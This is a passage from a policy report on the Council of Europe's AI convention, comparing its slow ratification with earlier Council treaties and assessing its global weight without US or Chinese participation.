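| First ratification | 29 September 1982 (Sweden) | 20 June 2002 (Albania) | 15 May 2026 (EU) |
| Time to first ratification | 20 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| Ratifications after 25 months | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Entry into force | 1 October 1985 | 1 July 2004 | Not in force on 23 October 2026 |
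| Time to entry into force | 4 years 8 months | 2 years 7 months | |

The AI convention is being ratified about as quickly as the data protection convention was, but much more slowly than the cybercrime convention. The cybercrime convention is the closer comparison because, like the AI convention, it needed five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The data protection convention needed all five from members. The AI convention would need four more ratifications before the end of December 2026 to enter into force as quickly as the cybercrime convention did.

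The EU now acts for 27 countries that might once have ratified one by one. This helps explain why thirty states signed the cybercrime convention on its first day, against ten signatories for the AI convention. It explains less of the gap in ratifications, because the first five states to ratify the cybercrime convention (Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania) were all outside the EU at the time. Those small countries brought that treaty into force, and the AI convention now depends on similar countries.

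North Macedonia ratified the cybercrime convention in September 2004, less than three years after signing it. That is a more hopeful precedent than the convention on access to official documents, which it took fifteen years to ratify.

States probably also had a stronger practical reason to join the cybercrime convention quickly, because their police could then get faster help from other Parties in tracing a hacker or preserving data on a foreign server. The AI convention offers cooperation and information exchange, but a government can get most of its benefits by changing its own law.

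### The treaty's international weight

Supporters see the Convention as a common standard for several continents. When it opened for signature, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wrote that "the European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", according to Eunews, and welcomed "a common approach" to AI compatible with democratic values. BusinessCloud's report on the British signature included the prediction that the treaty would ensure "a united front across the world". CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* says the EU's ratification gives the treaty more political and legal weight.

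The list of signatories partly supports this view. It includes states in Europe, Asia, North America and South America, several of which will never join the EU and would not accept its laws. But no African state took part in the negotiations or has signed, and so far only the EU has agreed to be bound. The EU already had stricter rules for many AI systems in the AI Act, so its ratification is weak evidence of whether the Convention can change what governments do elsewhere.

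More ratifications would not necessarily produce the same rules everywhere. The three private-sector declarations made so far differ, and the British minister valued the treaty because it would allow the United Kingdom to keep regulating by sector. A treaty this flexible may give governments a shared vocabulary and list of questions, such as who assesses a system and how people can complain, but still leave them with widely different answers.

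Sceptics point out that the largest AI developers are in the United States, which has not ratified, and China, which did not take part in the negotiations. In the House of Lords debate of June 2026, one member said that international agreements on AI depended on whether China was willing to join them and on the Americans, who preferred world leadership to international regulation. Another noted that the United States had recently restricted foreign nationals' access to certain advanced models. Such decisions can matter a great deal to other countries, and the Convention gives those countries no say in them.

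In the same debate, the minister's opening list of the international bodies through which the United Kingdom works on AI included the AI summits, the G7 group of large economies, the United Nations and national AI security institutes. She discussed the Convention only after a peer asked about it, a sign that it was a modest priority for the United Kingdom, even though the country had signed it.

China did not help negotiate the Convention, so it would need an invitation to join. Under Article 31, the Council of Europe can invite such states only after the Convention has entered into force, and only if every Party agrees. A delay in entry into force therefore also delays any invitations, and any single Party could later keep China out.

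How much these absences matter depends on the problem. If a Macedonian welfare office used AI to flag claims, North Macedonia would have to give the claimants the same protection whether or not the United States or China had ratified the Convention. The office would have to test the system even if an American company had built it. Most of the Convention's duties are similarly domestic, so the claim that it means little without the two largest AI powers goes too far.

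The objection is much stronger for the design of the most capable models. If an American or Chinese developer kept poor records of how it had tested a model, a Macedonian ministry could refuse to buy the model, but the treaty would not require the developer's own government to intervene. A small country has little power to make a large supplier change a product. The EU has more because companies want to sell there, and it uses that power through the AI Act.

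Some politicians in signatory states want a separate treaty for the gravest dangers of AI. The Swiss member of parliament Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues proposed that Switzerland use the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 to start talks on a binding agreement to control serious risks from particularly capable AI. According to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026), the government opposed the motion, although it partly shared the concern. The proposal indicates that even in a country preparing to ratify the Convention, some legislators do not think it deals with those risks.

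The cybercrime convention shows that a Council of Europe treaty can gain influence without every major power. It entered into force before the United States ratified it in 2006. Japan followed in 2012 and Canada in 2015, and the convention now has about 80 Parties, although China and Russia never joined. Russia instead proposed a rival treaty at the United Nations, and the General Assembly adopted a cybercrime convention in December 2024. Governments that dislike the Council of Europe's approach to AI, or resent having had no part in writing its AI convention, could also seek a UN treaty.
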